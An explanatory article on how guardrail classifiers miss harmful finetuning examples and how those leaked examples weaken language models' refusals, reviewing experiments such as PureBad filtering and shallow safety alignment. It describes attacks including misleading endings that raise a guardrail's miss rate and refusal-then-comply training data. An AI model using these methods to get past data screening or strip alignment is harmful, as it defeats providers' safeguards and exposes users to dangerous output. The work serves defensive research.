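# Guardrail false negatives and the safety of finetuned models

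## What is a guardrail false negative, and when does it reach a finetuned model?

A guardrail false negative is a harmful text that a guardrail model labels safe. A guardrail model is a classifier, usually a small language model finetuned for the purpose, that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe. Companies use these classifiers to monitor chatbots in operation and to screen a language model's training examples. A false negative during screening lets the harmful text into the training data.

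Finetuning is further training of an already trained model. A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from an enormous body of text. A company that wants the model to use its house style or handle its legal or medical vocabulary then trains it a little more on its own examples. The usual method is supervised finetuning, in which each example pairs a prompt with the response the company wants. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 pairs and recommends starting with 50.

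The training software computes the probability the model gave to each token of the response, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. Many services adjust only a small set of weights to save money; Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* names low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as its technique for this. The procedure does not distinguish good responses from bad ones, so the model becomes more likely to produce whatever responses the file contains.

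A provider normally trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Both this training and the resulting behaviour are called safety alignment. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual order of work in their survey of the field, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. The provider first aligns the model, either by supervised finetuning (on harmful questions with safe answers, for instance) or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that people prefer. It then finetunes the aligned model on a customer's data, and this is usually the last change to the model's weights. According to Huang and colleagues, providers do not usually repeat the alignment afterwards because doing so for every job would take too much computing and might spoil the customisation.

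### One example on its way through the pipeline

In hosted finetuning, the customer uploads a file, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the finetuned model over the internet. The customer chooses the data, and the provider controls nearly everything else.

Suppose a firm that sells locks wants a support chatbot and uploads 10,000 logged conversations. In one of them, a customer asks how to get into a neighbour's flat while the neighbour is away, and a careless employee explains. Nobody at the firm has read all the conversations. Huang and colleagues think this kind of accident is more common than deliberate poisoning, but they also take seriously the risk that a user might upload harmful data on purpose, draw harmful answers from the finetuned model, and leave the provider legally liable.

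The guardrail model returns a verdict on the conversation. Under the simplest rule, filtering, the provider drops every example judged unsafe and trains on the rest. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), a study of how to protect models during such training, calls this rejection sampling. The verdict applies to the whole example, so an "unsafe" verdict removes the entire lock conversation from the data. If the verdict is "safe", the conversation becomes a leaked example and counts in training as much as any harmless one. The model also trains on it more than once, since training usually makes several passes over the data; Huang and colleagues made 20 in one set of experiments. The provider then releases the model, which some services test first.

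Not all commercial services filter line by line. Under the procedure in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, harmful content above a set severity makes the entire job fail, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories of harm it found and asks them to fix the data and try again. For a file with many harmful examples, this is stricter than filtering at first, because the guardrail would have to miss all of them for the job to go through. But a customer who deletes only the flagged lines and resubmits has filtered the file by hand, and the examples the guardrail missed are still in it.

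### From token scores to a verdict

A guardrail model built on a language model produces its verdict as a next token. Given the conversation and an instruction to classify it, the model assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. Only two of these matter here, the score s for the token "safe" and the score u for the token "unsafe". *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* gives the standard way to turn them into a probability:

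P(safe) = exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(u)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − u)))

The second form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the lock conversation gets 1.2 for "safe" and 0.4 for "unsafe", the difference is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69.

The guardrail labels a text safe if its probability of being safe is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, "safe" only needs the higher score, so the lock conversation, at 0.69, stays in the data. With a threshold of 0.75, the provider drops it. A higher threshold catches more harmful examples but also throws out more harmless ones, and every threshold involves this trade-off unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly. A score of 0.69 does not necessarily mean that 69 in 100 such conversations are harmless, and one has to check that against labelled data.

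A threshold can be a severity level instead of a probability. Microsoft grades text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four severity levels, from safe to high. Customers cannot change the cut-off Microsoft sets for finetuning.

### The four outcomes, and what leaks

In classification terms, an unsafe verdict is a "positive". A harmful example is a true positive if the guardrail flags it and a false negative, or miss, if the guardrail labels it safe. A harmless example is a false positive if the guardrail flags it and a true negative if the guardrail labels it safe. These categories depend on a separate judgement of what is harmful, normally the labels that people gave to a test set, and people disagree about those labels.

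Four numbers determine what leaks. Let n be the number of uploaded examples and p the share of them that are harmful. Let b be the false-negative rate, the share of harmful examples that the guardrail labels safe, and a the false-positive rate, the share of harmless examples that it flags. The upload holds n·p harmful examples, and a fraction b of them gets through, so the expected number of leaked examples is n·p·b. The harmless examples that survive number n·(1−p)·(1−a). Dividing the leaked examples by everything kept, n cancels:

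leaked share of the kept data = p·b / (p·b + (1−p)(1−a))

This example assumes that 1% of the lock firm's 10,000 conversations are harmful and that the guardrail has a false-positive rate of 3.64%. The first value of b is 18%, which comes from a test of Llama Guard-3-8B, a guardrail model from Meta. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested the model on PureBad, a small finetuning set made up entirely of harmful prompt and response pairs, and it missed 18% of the examples.

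| | Flagged and dropped | Labelled safe and kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 82 true positives | 18 false negatives |
| Harmless (9,900) | about 360 false positives | about 9,540 true negatives |

Eighteen harmful examples leak and make up about 0.19% of the remaining data. In the same test, IBM's Granite Guardian-3.1-2B missed 3%. At that rate, three examples leak and make up about 0.03% of the remaining data.

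The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds that a random example is harmful are p to (1−p), and filtering multiplies them by b/(1−a). In the example, the weaker guardrail cuts the odds to a little under a fifth of their original value, and the stronger one cuts them to about a thirty-second. False positives raise the leaked share very slightly, because they remove harmless examples that would have diluted the leaked ones. If the false-positive rate a were zero, the leaked share at b = 18% would be 0.18% instead of 0.19%.

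False positives do affect the customer's data. About 360 of the 442 conversations that the guardrail flags are harmless, so four in five deletions are mistakes, even though the guardrail is right about more than 96% of harmless examples. This happens whenever harmful examples are rare. In the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe that the user considered clean, though outsiders can't check. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) raised a less clear-cut case with Microsoft. The service had stopped a job because it flagged 70 items for violence, but the customer needed those items to train a classifier. The text may well have been violent, so whether flagging it was an error depends on whether the guardrail should take the data's purpose into account.

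The harmful share of the upload, p, matters as much as the false negative rate, b. If 10% of a 10,000-example upload is harmful and b is 18%, the guardrail misses 180 harmful examples, about 2% of the kept data. If the whole upload is harmful, all the kept data is harmful too, and a better guardrail only reduces the amount. The provider does not know p in advance, and a malicious customer chooses it.

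The leaked count is an average, so harmful examples can still get through when it is low. With 100 harmful examples and a 3% false-negative rate, at least one gets through in about 95% of uploads, if the misses are independent. The rate b also depends on both the guardrail and the kind of data, so a rate measured on one test set may not hold for the next upload. A user who knows the guardrail can also raise b. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* raised Granite Guardian's false-negative rate on PureBad from 3% to 34% by adding a misleading passage to the end of each harmful response.

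### A miss at run time and a miss in training data

When a guardrail filters a deployed chatbot's prompts and answers, a false negative lets through one harmful prompt or answer. That can be serious, but it doesn't change the model. The model's safety alignment may still lead it to refuse a prompt the guardrail missed, and the guardrail checks the next request separately.

When a guardrail misses a harmful training example, finetuning on it changes the weights that produce every later answer, so the effect can extend beyond the example's subject. Stanford HAI, summarising experiments on two models, reported that finetuning on 10 explicitly harmful examples overrode much of their safety alignment, at a cost of $0.20 through OpenAI's service. The models became more willing to answer a broad range of harmful requests, including requests for bomb-making instructions and malware, which the finetuning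 examples had not covered. Stanford HAI interprets this as finetuning mostly removing alignment and exposing behaviour the models already had. If so, the lock conversation could also weaken refusals on unrelated subjects.

Ten examples is the minimum for a finetuning job on Microsoft's service, and Microsoft tells customers that so few are not enough to noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true of style or subject knowledge but not of refusals. However, the 10 examples in that experiment were the whole training set, whereas the 18 leaked examples above are mixed with about 9,500 harmless ones, so the result may not apply to them.

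Huang and colleagues report related evidence from Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training it on harmful examples lowered its loss on other, unseen harmful examples, as one would expect if it were learning to comply in general rather than memorising particular answers. When they mixed harmful examples into training data for sentiment classification, the model gave more harmful answers as the share of harmful examples rose. Its accuracy on the task barely changed, so a customer who tested only that task would find nothing wrong.

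Finetuning would not be entirely safe even if the guardrail caught every harmful example. The survey cites several studies in which finetuning on harmless data alone weakened a model's refusals. The false-negative rate and the formula above therefore apply only to damage from harmful examples that the guardrail misses.

### Where finetuning happens now

For several years the best-known route was OpenAI's self-serve service, which opened for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it. The company is now closing the service in steps. According to its timeline, organisations that had never run a finetuning job lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer start new jobs from 2 July, and the remaining customers will lose that ability on 6 January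 2027. Existing finetuned models will keep running until their base models shut down, which is scheduled for 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building with AI models, gives customers more time. Its June 2026 schedule lets existing customers finetune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. For everyone else, training was to end when the base models retired in October 2026. Microsoft also offers restricted access to reinforcement finetuning of GPT-5. This method trains a model on scores for its own answers, so the customer does not supply responses for it to imitate.

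Foundry also hosts finetuning of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026 Microsoft listed four in preview, ranging in size from Ministral-3B to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Other companies specialise in this service. With Tinker, customers supply the data and write the training loop, and Thinking Machines Lab runs the training on its own machines (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026). Together AI offers a similar service for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi (*Together Post-Training*). Some firms train more extensively. Thomson Reuters, for example, puts an open-weight model through several stages of training on its own data, according to Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026).

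This shift changes who has to worry about false negatives. When a service accepts a file and returns a model, the provider can put a guardrail between the two. When customers write the training loop, their code selects the examples for each step, so they have to do at least part of the filtering. A firm that trains on its own hardware has no guardrail unless it installs one.

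## How much less safe is a model finetuned on data the guardrail missed?

Researchers have measured the damage directly in two experiments. In each, they ran a guardrail over a set of harmful examples, finetuned models on the ones it missed, and checked how often the models then gave harmful answers. Filtering reduced the damage both times, but by less than the false-negative rate alone would suggest. A guardrail that missed 3% of a harmful dataset left between an eighth and a quarter of the damage, depending on the test, and one that missed 26% left about half. The models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Neither experiment fully separates the effect of the misses from other things that changed along with them.

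### Filtering a file in which everything is harmful

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with about 1 billion parameters. The researchers imagined a malicious customer who uploads only PureBad. They finetuned the model on the whole file and, separately for each of two guardrails, on the examples that guardrail did not flag.

They then gave each finetuned model the harmful prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and had GPT-4o judge the responses. The safety score is the percentage of responses it judged safe. AdvBench consists of short requests for harmful help, such as instructions for knocking a website offline. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists its size as 520 prompts. HEx-PHI comes from the same 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues as PureBad, and its prompts cover uses that AI companies'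 policies prohibit. The reported HEx-PHI scores are consistent with a set of 330 prompts.

| Training data | Harmful examples trained on | AdvBench safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 90.19 |
| PureBad, filtered by Granite Guardian-3.1-2B (misses 3%) | about 3 | 79.23 |
| PureBad, filtered by Llama Guard-3-8B (misses 18%) | about 18 | 56.35 |
| PureBad, unfiltered | 100 | 3.27 |

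The original model scored 75.45 on HEx-PHI. Its score fell to 4.85 after training on the unfiltered file, but only to 56.36 when the file was first filtered with Granite Guardian. Filtering barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which was 47.18% without filtering and 47.26% with it.

Training on all of PureBad lowered the model's AdvBench score by 86.92 points. When Granite Guardian filtered the data first, only 3% of the harmful examples got through, but the score still fell by 10.96 points, or 13% of the unfiltered drop. Llama Guard let through 18% of the examples, and the score fell by 33.84 points, or 39% of the unfiltered drop. On HEx-PHI, the 3% that Granite Guardian missed caused a drop 27% as large as the unfiltered one. The first few harmful examples therefore seem to do more harm each than later ones, partly because a model that already answers nearly every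 harmful request can't become much less safe.

The researchers also finetuned on the version of PureBad with misleading endings, where Granite Guardian missed 34% of the examples. The model scored 14.81 on AdvBench with filtering and 1.35 without it. It scored 3.63 on HEx-PHI in both cases, so by that measure, filtering out two-thirds of the harmful examples made the model no safer.

The counts in the table assume that PureBad has 100 examples. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) used a PureBad set of that size, and a Llama Guard model labelled 13 of the 100 examples safe. This 13% is slightly lower than the 18% above, perhaps because the two projects used different versions of the guardrail. If PureBad has 100 examples, about 15 extra examples account for the whole difference between the two filtered models.

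### What changes along with the miss rate

Several things differ between the runs, so the experiment doesn't show that 15 extra percentage points of misses generally reduce safety by 23 points.

Every example in the upload is harmful, so the filter changes the amount of training but not the harmful share of the training data. The researchers made 10 passes over the data with a batch size of 4 per device, where a batch is the set of examples used for one weight update. If they used one device, the model trained on 3 examples received 10 updates, the one trained on 18 received 50, and the one trained on the full file received 250. Ten updates may not change a model much, whatever the examples contain. Part of Granite Guardian's advantage could therefore come from leaving the model very few examples to train on.

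One could test this by padding each file to 100 examples with harmless text, which would show what happens when a customer has a few bad lines in a normal file. Another method is to repeat the leaked examples until every run has the same number of updates, which would show how much a model can learn from three examples with enough repetition.

The leaked examples may also differ in kind from the ones the guardrail caught. A guardrail tends to miss examples that are mild, ambiguous or oddly worded, and different guardrails miss different examples. Three random examples from PureBad might have done more or less damage than the three that got past Granite Guardian.

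It is still plausible that so few examples matter. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports widespread safety failures on three benchmarks after standard LoRA finetuning on only 10 harmful examples. A model that still responds safely to more than half of AdvBench after training on 18 is only mildly affected by comparison.

The comparison between guardrails also rests on one model of 1 billion parameters. Without filtering, larger models became much less safe too. Training on all of PureBad lowered the AdvBench score from 99.81 to 3.27 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 73.65 to 1.15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is an open question whether larger models would lose as much from 3 or 18 leaked examples.

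### A mostly harmless file, and a missing control

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* also tests a dataset closer to what an honest customer might upload. It replaces 5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with examples from PureBad. The same 1-billion-parameter model scored 4.23 on AdvBench and 5.15 on HEx-PHI without a filter, and 55.19 and 41.82 with Granite Guardian.

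These filtered scores are surprisingly low, given that filtering an entirely harmful upload with the same guardrail gave 79.23 and 56.36. If the guardrail again missed 3% of the PureBad examples and dropped no mathematics, the formula from the previous section gives a leaked share of about 0.16%, or one leaked example for roughly 630 mathematics problems. So the model was less safe after finetuning on an almost entirely harmless file than after finetuning on a file that contained only a few harmful examples and nothing else.

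There are at least three possible explanations. Finetuning on mathematics problems may itself have weakened the model's refusals. The longer training may have increased the effect of the harmful examples the guardrail missed. Or the guardrail may have missed more of them than the first experiment suggests. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, and 5% of that is more than 370, so the researchers must have either used only part of GSM8K or repeated PureBad examples. If they repeated examples, the guardrail would have missed about 11 harmful examples instead of 3.

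A model trained on the mathematics alone would largely settle how much of the filtered model's safety loss came from the misses, but the paper doesn't include one. If that model had scored 60 on AdvBench, the misses would account for about 5 of the 35 points that the filtered model lost. If it had scored 90, they would account for nearly all of them.

There is some reason to suspect that the mathematics data weakens safety. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for harmless-seeming training examples that have this effect. They computed each example's gradient, which describes how training on it would change the weights, and compared it with the gradients of unsafe responses. Arithmetic told as a story, which is a fair description of GSM8K, was one of the recurring patterns among the closest matches. They also cite He and colleagues (2024), who used a similar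 method to pick out 100 harmless examples. Finetuning on these made a model comply with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Mathematics questions were overrepresented among the selected examples.

Other harmless data can have large effects too. In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) finetuned four models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The models then complied with 24% to 62% of HEx-PHI's harmful requests. Removing the examples that their method scored as riskiest cut this to 9% to 17%, while removing the same number at random hardly helped. Wang and colleagues saw only modest damage from ordinary harmless data in their setting, and they add that moderation tools flag some examples in datasets that researchers usually treat as harmless.

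Two results point the other way. The first comes from another run on the same mixture of mathematics and PureBad, in which *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* replaced filtering with a loss that uses the guardrail's score to weight each part of a response. That model scored 95.00 on AdvBench, higher than before finetuning. The new loss is practically the same as the ordinary one on text that the guardrail rates as safe, which includes nearly all of GSM8K, so the model learned the mathematics in much the usual way and stayed safe. But on text that the guardrail rates as harmful, the loss pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, which could have repaired damage from the mathematics.

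The second comes from *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which mixed 1,000 GSM8K problems with 100 harmful examples, filtered the mixture with its own gradient-based method, and finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. The finetuned model refused all 100 AdvBench questions it was asked, which suggests that mathematics training does not always make a model less safe. But the filter may also have removed the riskier mathematics problems, and the model is eight times as large.

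These two runs make it more likely that the missed examples caused much of the loss of safety in the 5% experiment, but they don't justify attributing all 35 points to those examples.

### Twenty-five finetuning jobs with a clean comparison

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, did include the control. They took five open chat models: Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. They finetuned each on five tasks:

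- SQL: turning questions into database queries (77,577 training examples)
- CHEAT: telling human-written abstracts from ones that an AI had polished (29,790)
- NL2BASH: turning English descriptions into Bash commands (26,797)
- SAMSum: summarising chat conversations (14,732)
- TOXIC: detecting toxic prompts (5,082)

The researchers took 1,500 question and answer pairs from BeaverTails that human annotators had labelled harmful. They tested five guardrails on these pairs and chose GPT-4o, which did best. It missed 392 pairs, a false-negative rate of 26%. For each task, they finetuned three copies of each model: one on the clean task data alone, one on that data plus the 392 missed pairs, and one on that data plus all 1,500.

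To measure safety, they asked each finetuned model 700 harmful questions from the BeaverTails test set, across 14 categories, and had a separate classifier judge the answers. The harmful rate is the percentage of questions that got a harmful answer. Before finetuning, it was 0% for both Llama 2 models, 2.4% for Qwen, 4.6% for Gemma and 11.7% for Mistral. The table gives the harmful rates after finetuning on clean, filtered and unfiltered data, in that order.

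| Task | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 4.5 / 46.6 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 27.6 / 59.5 | 0.0 / 27.9 / 57.7 | 13.7 / 51.4 / 54.7 | 3.1 / 43.3 / 52.8 |
| CHEAT | 3.9 / 32.1 / 64.0 | 0.0 / 4.6 / 56.4 | 0.0 / 8.4 / 56.4 | 13.7 / 49.9 / 52.9 | 3.7 / 36.1 / 51.3 |
| NL2BASH | 4.4 / 37.4 / 63.7 | 0.0 / 10.6 / 62.0 | 1.3 / 23.4 / 61.9 | 21.3 / 50.0 / 56.4 | 4.7 / 42.0 / 52.4 |
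| SAMSum | 4.1 / 25.7 / 62.9 | 0.9 / 4.1 / 40.6 | 0.0 / 7.1 / 57.1 | 17.9 / 41.3 / 54.6 | 4.4 / 33.6 / 52.6 |
| TOXIC | 3.7 / 39.4 / 60.7 | 0.0 / 12.4 / 58.9 | 0.0 / 24.0 / 57.6 | 9.6 / 50.9 / 56.4 | 2.6 / 40.3 / 54.1 |

In the clean runs, these tasks did little damage by themselves. Only Mistral's harmful rate rose noticeably, to 21.3% at worst, and on TOXIC it fell slightly. Adding the 392 missed pairs raised the harmful rate in all 25 cases. In these filtered runs, the rates ranged from 4.1% to 27.9% for the Llama 2 models and from 25.7% to 51.4% for the other three. This is the best evidence that false negatives do damage in otherwise ordinary finetuning data, because the task examples were the same with and without them.

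Averaged over the 25 combinations, the harmful rate was 4.7% after finetuning on clean data, 30.8% on filtered data and 56.8% on unfiltered data. GPT-4o removed 74% of the harmful pairs, but this prevented only half of the increase in the harmful rate.

The average hides large differences between models. Filtering prevented about four-fifths of the increase for Llama 2 7B and about a sixth for Mistral. On SQL, filtering lowered Mistral's harmful rate from 54.7% to 51.4%, which a user would hardly notice. On CHEAT, it lowered Llama 2 7B's rate from 56.4% to 4.6%. A provider that tested its guardrail only with Llama 2 could badly misjudge how well it would protect Mistral.

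### Limits of the clean comparison

Yang and colleagues' design avoids one of the main problems with the PureBad experiment, where the runs being compared had very different amounts of training. They made a single pass over the data in batches of 96, so an SQL run took about 810 updates with the 392 missed pairs and about 820 with all 1,500. On TOXIC, the smallest dataset, the counts were roughly 57 and 69, still much closer than the 10 and 50 in the PureBad experiment.

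Filtering changes both the number and the kind of harmful pairs, so comparing filtered with unfiltered data does not isolate the effect of having fewer of them. GPT-4o presumably caught the most blatant pairs, so the 392 it missed are probably not typical of the 1,500. Some may be mislabelled, or borderline cases where the annotators were stricter than GPT-4o. To help address this, the next section compares runs with 100 and 500 randomly chosen pairs. The comparison with clean data is more reliable, because the 392 pairs made every model less safe, whatever they contained.

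With filtered data, all five models had their highest harmful rate on SQL, where the leaked pairs made up 0.5% of the training data, and their lowest on SAMSum, where they made up 2.6%. Dilution alone would have produced the opposite order. But the tasks also differ in subject, format and number of updates, and these results don't show which of those differences is responsible.

The test questions and the harmful training pairs both come from BeaverTails, so the finetuned model might show less damage on differently worded requests. PureBad and HEx-PHI also share an origin, but AdvBench comes from a different group, and scores on it fell sharply too. It therefore seems unlikely that the damage is limited to questions resembling the training data.

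The filtering was also more favourable than it would be in practice. The researchers ran GPT-4o only on the 1,500 harmful pairs, not the task data, so there were no false positives. A real provider would screen the whole file, and on TOXIC that could flag examples the task needs, as happened with the Azure customer's classifier in the previous section.

### Changing the filter and measuring the model again

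Hu and colleagues' paper is the 2026 study closest to a direct test of guardrail choice. They tested their own filter alongside OpenAI's Moderation tool and Llama Guard, which both judge the content of an example. They mixed 1,000 conversations to be summarised with 100 harmful examples, removed what each filter flagged, and finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. They asked each finetuned model 100 questions from AdvBench and counted the responses that contained no refusal phrase. The table gives these counts as percentages, with the standard deviation where the researchers ran five repetitions.

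| Harmful examples | No filter | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATharm: harmful questions with direct answers | 98 | 75 | 7 |
| Anthropic red-teaming conversations | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Identity shift: training the model to be an obedient persona | 75 ± 12 | 29 ± 14 | 53 ± 25 |

On LATharm, the finetuned model's safety depended heavily on which guardrail filtered the data. The original model failed to refuse 4% of the questions. After finetuning, that rate stayed close to 4% with Llama Guard but rose to three-quarters with OpenAI Moderation. These rates count responses without refusal phrases, which is a crude measure of harm, but GPT-4.1's ratings show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the responses averaged 1.21 with Llama Guard and 3.86 with OpenAI Moderation.

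The order reversed on the identity-shift data, which contains little overtly harmful content, and Llama Guard left the model less safe on average than OpenAI Moderation did. Neither filter is better in every case, so testing on one kind of harmful data can lead to choosing the wrong guardrail for another. The differences on the red-teaming conversations are too small to be meaningful with 100 test questions; filtering with OpenAI Moderation did not really make the model worse.

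With Llama Guard and the identity-shift data, the standard deviation across repetitions was 25 percentage points, although only the random seed changed. The PureBad experiment gives one score for each guardrail, and the two scores differ by 23 points. The gap is in the expected direction and is far too large to be explained by sampling error in the 520 prompts, but repeated training runs might produce a noticeably larger or smaller one.

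Hu and colleagues also varied the harmless task while keeping LATharm as the harmful data. After filtering with OpenAI Moderation, the model failed to refuse 52% of the questions when the task was GSM8K, 87% when it was news classification, and 98% when it was the easier of two sets of science questions. Without a filter, the model failed to refuse at least 96% for all three tasks. If the researchers used the same 100 harmful examples throughout, Moderation missed the same ones each time, yet the safety it preserved ranged from almost half to none. This variation, like the differences between models that Yang and colleagues found, is a reason not to predict the loss of safety from a false-negative rate.

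The paper does not report how many harmful examples each filter missed, so its results cannot be compared directly with the 3%, 18% and 26% above. Of these experiments, only the PureBad experiment pairs two guardrails' known miss rates with the safety of the resulting models.

The false-negative rate doesn't count any damage from harmless examples. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 training examples for general chat models, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most like those of unsafe responses. Models from three families trained on the rest were better at resisting GCG, an automated method that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. GCG's success rate fell by up to 22%, a larger improvement than the researchers got by filtering the data with a language model's judgments. Many of the removed examples were records of failed tool use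 or simple coding tasks, which a guardrail would be right to label safe.

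## What decides how much damage a missed example does?

Yang and colleagues ran 25 finetuning jobs with the same 392 missed pairs, and the resulting harmful rates ranged from 4.1% to 51.4%. The false-negative rate was 26% every time, so it can't explain the difference. The damage depends on the number of leaked examples, their content, the model, the task data around them and the training settings. The leaked share of the file is easy to compute but a poor guide to the damage. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and some comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

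### What training does with a leaked example

Filtering gives each uploaded example i a weight w of 0 or 1. Training then minimises

L = Σ w_i · ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. A flagged example has weight 0, and a leaked one has weight 1, like every harmless one. It makes no difference whether the guardrail gave it a 51% or a 99% probability of being safe, because the threshold discards that information. At any given point in training, the leaked lock conversation pushes the weights exactly as hard as it would have without a guardrail.

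The guardrail does change the state of the model when it reaches a missed example. For a single token with probability p, the slope of −log p with respect to the token's own logit is −(1−p). If the model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001, training pushes that token's logit up with a force of 0.999. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, the force is only 0.1. In an unfiltered file full of harmful examples, the later ones change the model little because it already complies by the time it reaches them. After filtering, the few missed examples reach a model that still refuses, so each one changes it more. This probably explains part of why removing 97% of PureBad in the previous section prevented much less than 97% of the damage.

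### Why a few examples affect unrelated requests

The ten-example experiment that Stanford HAI summarised comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They trained two chat models for five passes on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and nothing else, then tested them on 330 harmful requests that did not overlap with the training data. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated at the highest of five levels of harm.

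| Model | Original | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

With 10 examples, the Llama run took only five weight updates. The researchers also used a system prompt that told the model to always execute users' instructions, but the original models refused almost everything under the same prompt.

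Five updates are far too few to teach a model a broad range of dangerous knowledge, which supports Stanford HAI's view that finetuning mostly removes alignment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that refusals are easy to remove because safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, and the rest follows from how the reply begins. They call this shallow safety alignment.

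The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but forcing it to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%. When the chat version was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and this rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

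The same paper tracked the chat version as it trained on 100 harmful examples. The loss and the gradients were by far the largest at the first few tokens of the response, because the aligned model assigned those tokens the lowest probability. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

This suggests how training on the lock conversation could change the model's response to a request about malware. The employee's reply might begin "First, you need to", and training makes such an opening more likely after a request the model would otherwise refuse. The model refuses requests about locks, malware and bombs in much the same words, so if training makes those words less likely in general, the model will refuse less often on all three subjects. Once it has begun to comply, it completes the answer using knowledge from its original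 training.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has those words, so the later words produce little loss and little learning. The paper's idealised version assumes that, after some position, the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1−ε. The gradient of its predictions at those positions is then smaller than C·√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights, so the gradient approaches zero as ε does. In measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but stayed well short of 1. The same reasoning applies to a harmful example that the guardrail misses, since most of a harmful answer is also easy to predict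 once it has begun.

Later work on newer models supports the link between refusals and a small number of tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens that a safety-trained Qwen model favoured more than its base version did, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. During ordinary finetuning on data that included harmful examples, the scores of the 50 tokens fell sharply at the first four positions of the answer. However, blocking the 50 tokens entirely only raised the success rate to 41.5%, so the model could still avoid many harmful answers without them.

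A leaked example can also do damage when its first tokens are safe. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* put a refusal at the start of every harmful response in PureBad before training on it. The model's AdvBench safety score still fell to 3.65, about as low as with the original responses, because the model had learned to refuse and then answer anyway. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that inserting a short harmful passage well into a refusal can make the rest of the reply harmful.

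How far alignment extends into a reply depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form at positions 20 to 100. Models also appear to recognise harm well beyond the opening of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the model's turn into partly written replies, and found that internal activations at that marker separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly the longer the reply had run. So a missed example may weaken the connection between recognising harm and refusing, while leaving the recognition largely intact.

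### The number of leaked examples or their share

A simplified calculation suggests that the number of leaked examples should matter more than their share of the file. Suppose each update moves the weights by a learning rate η times the average gradient of a batch of B examples. A leaked example with gradient g moves the weights by η·g/B each time it comes up. If k examples leak and training makes E passes over the data, their combined push is about

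η · g · E · k / B

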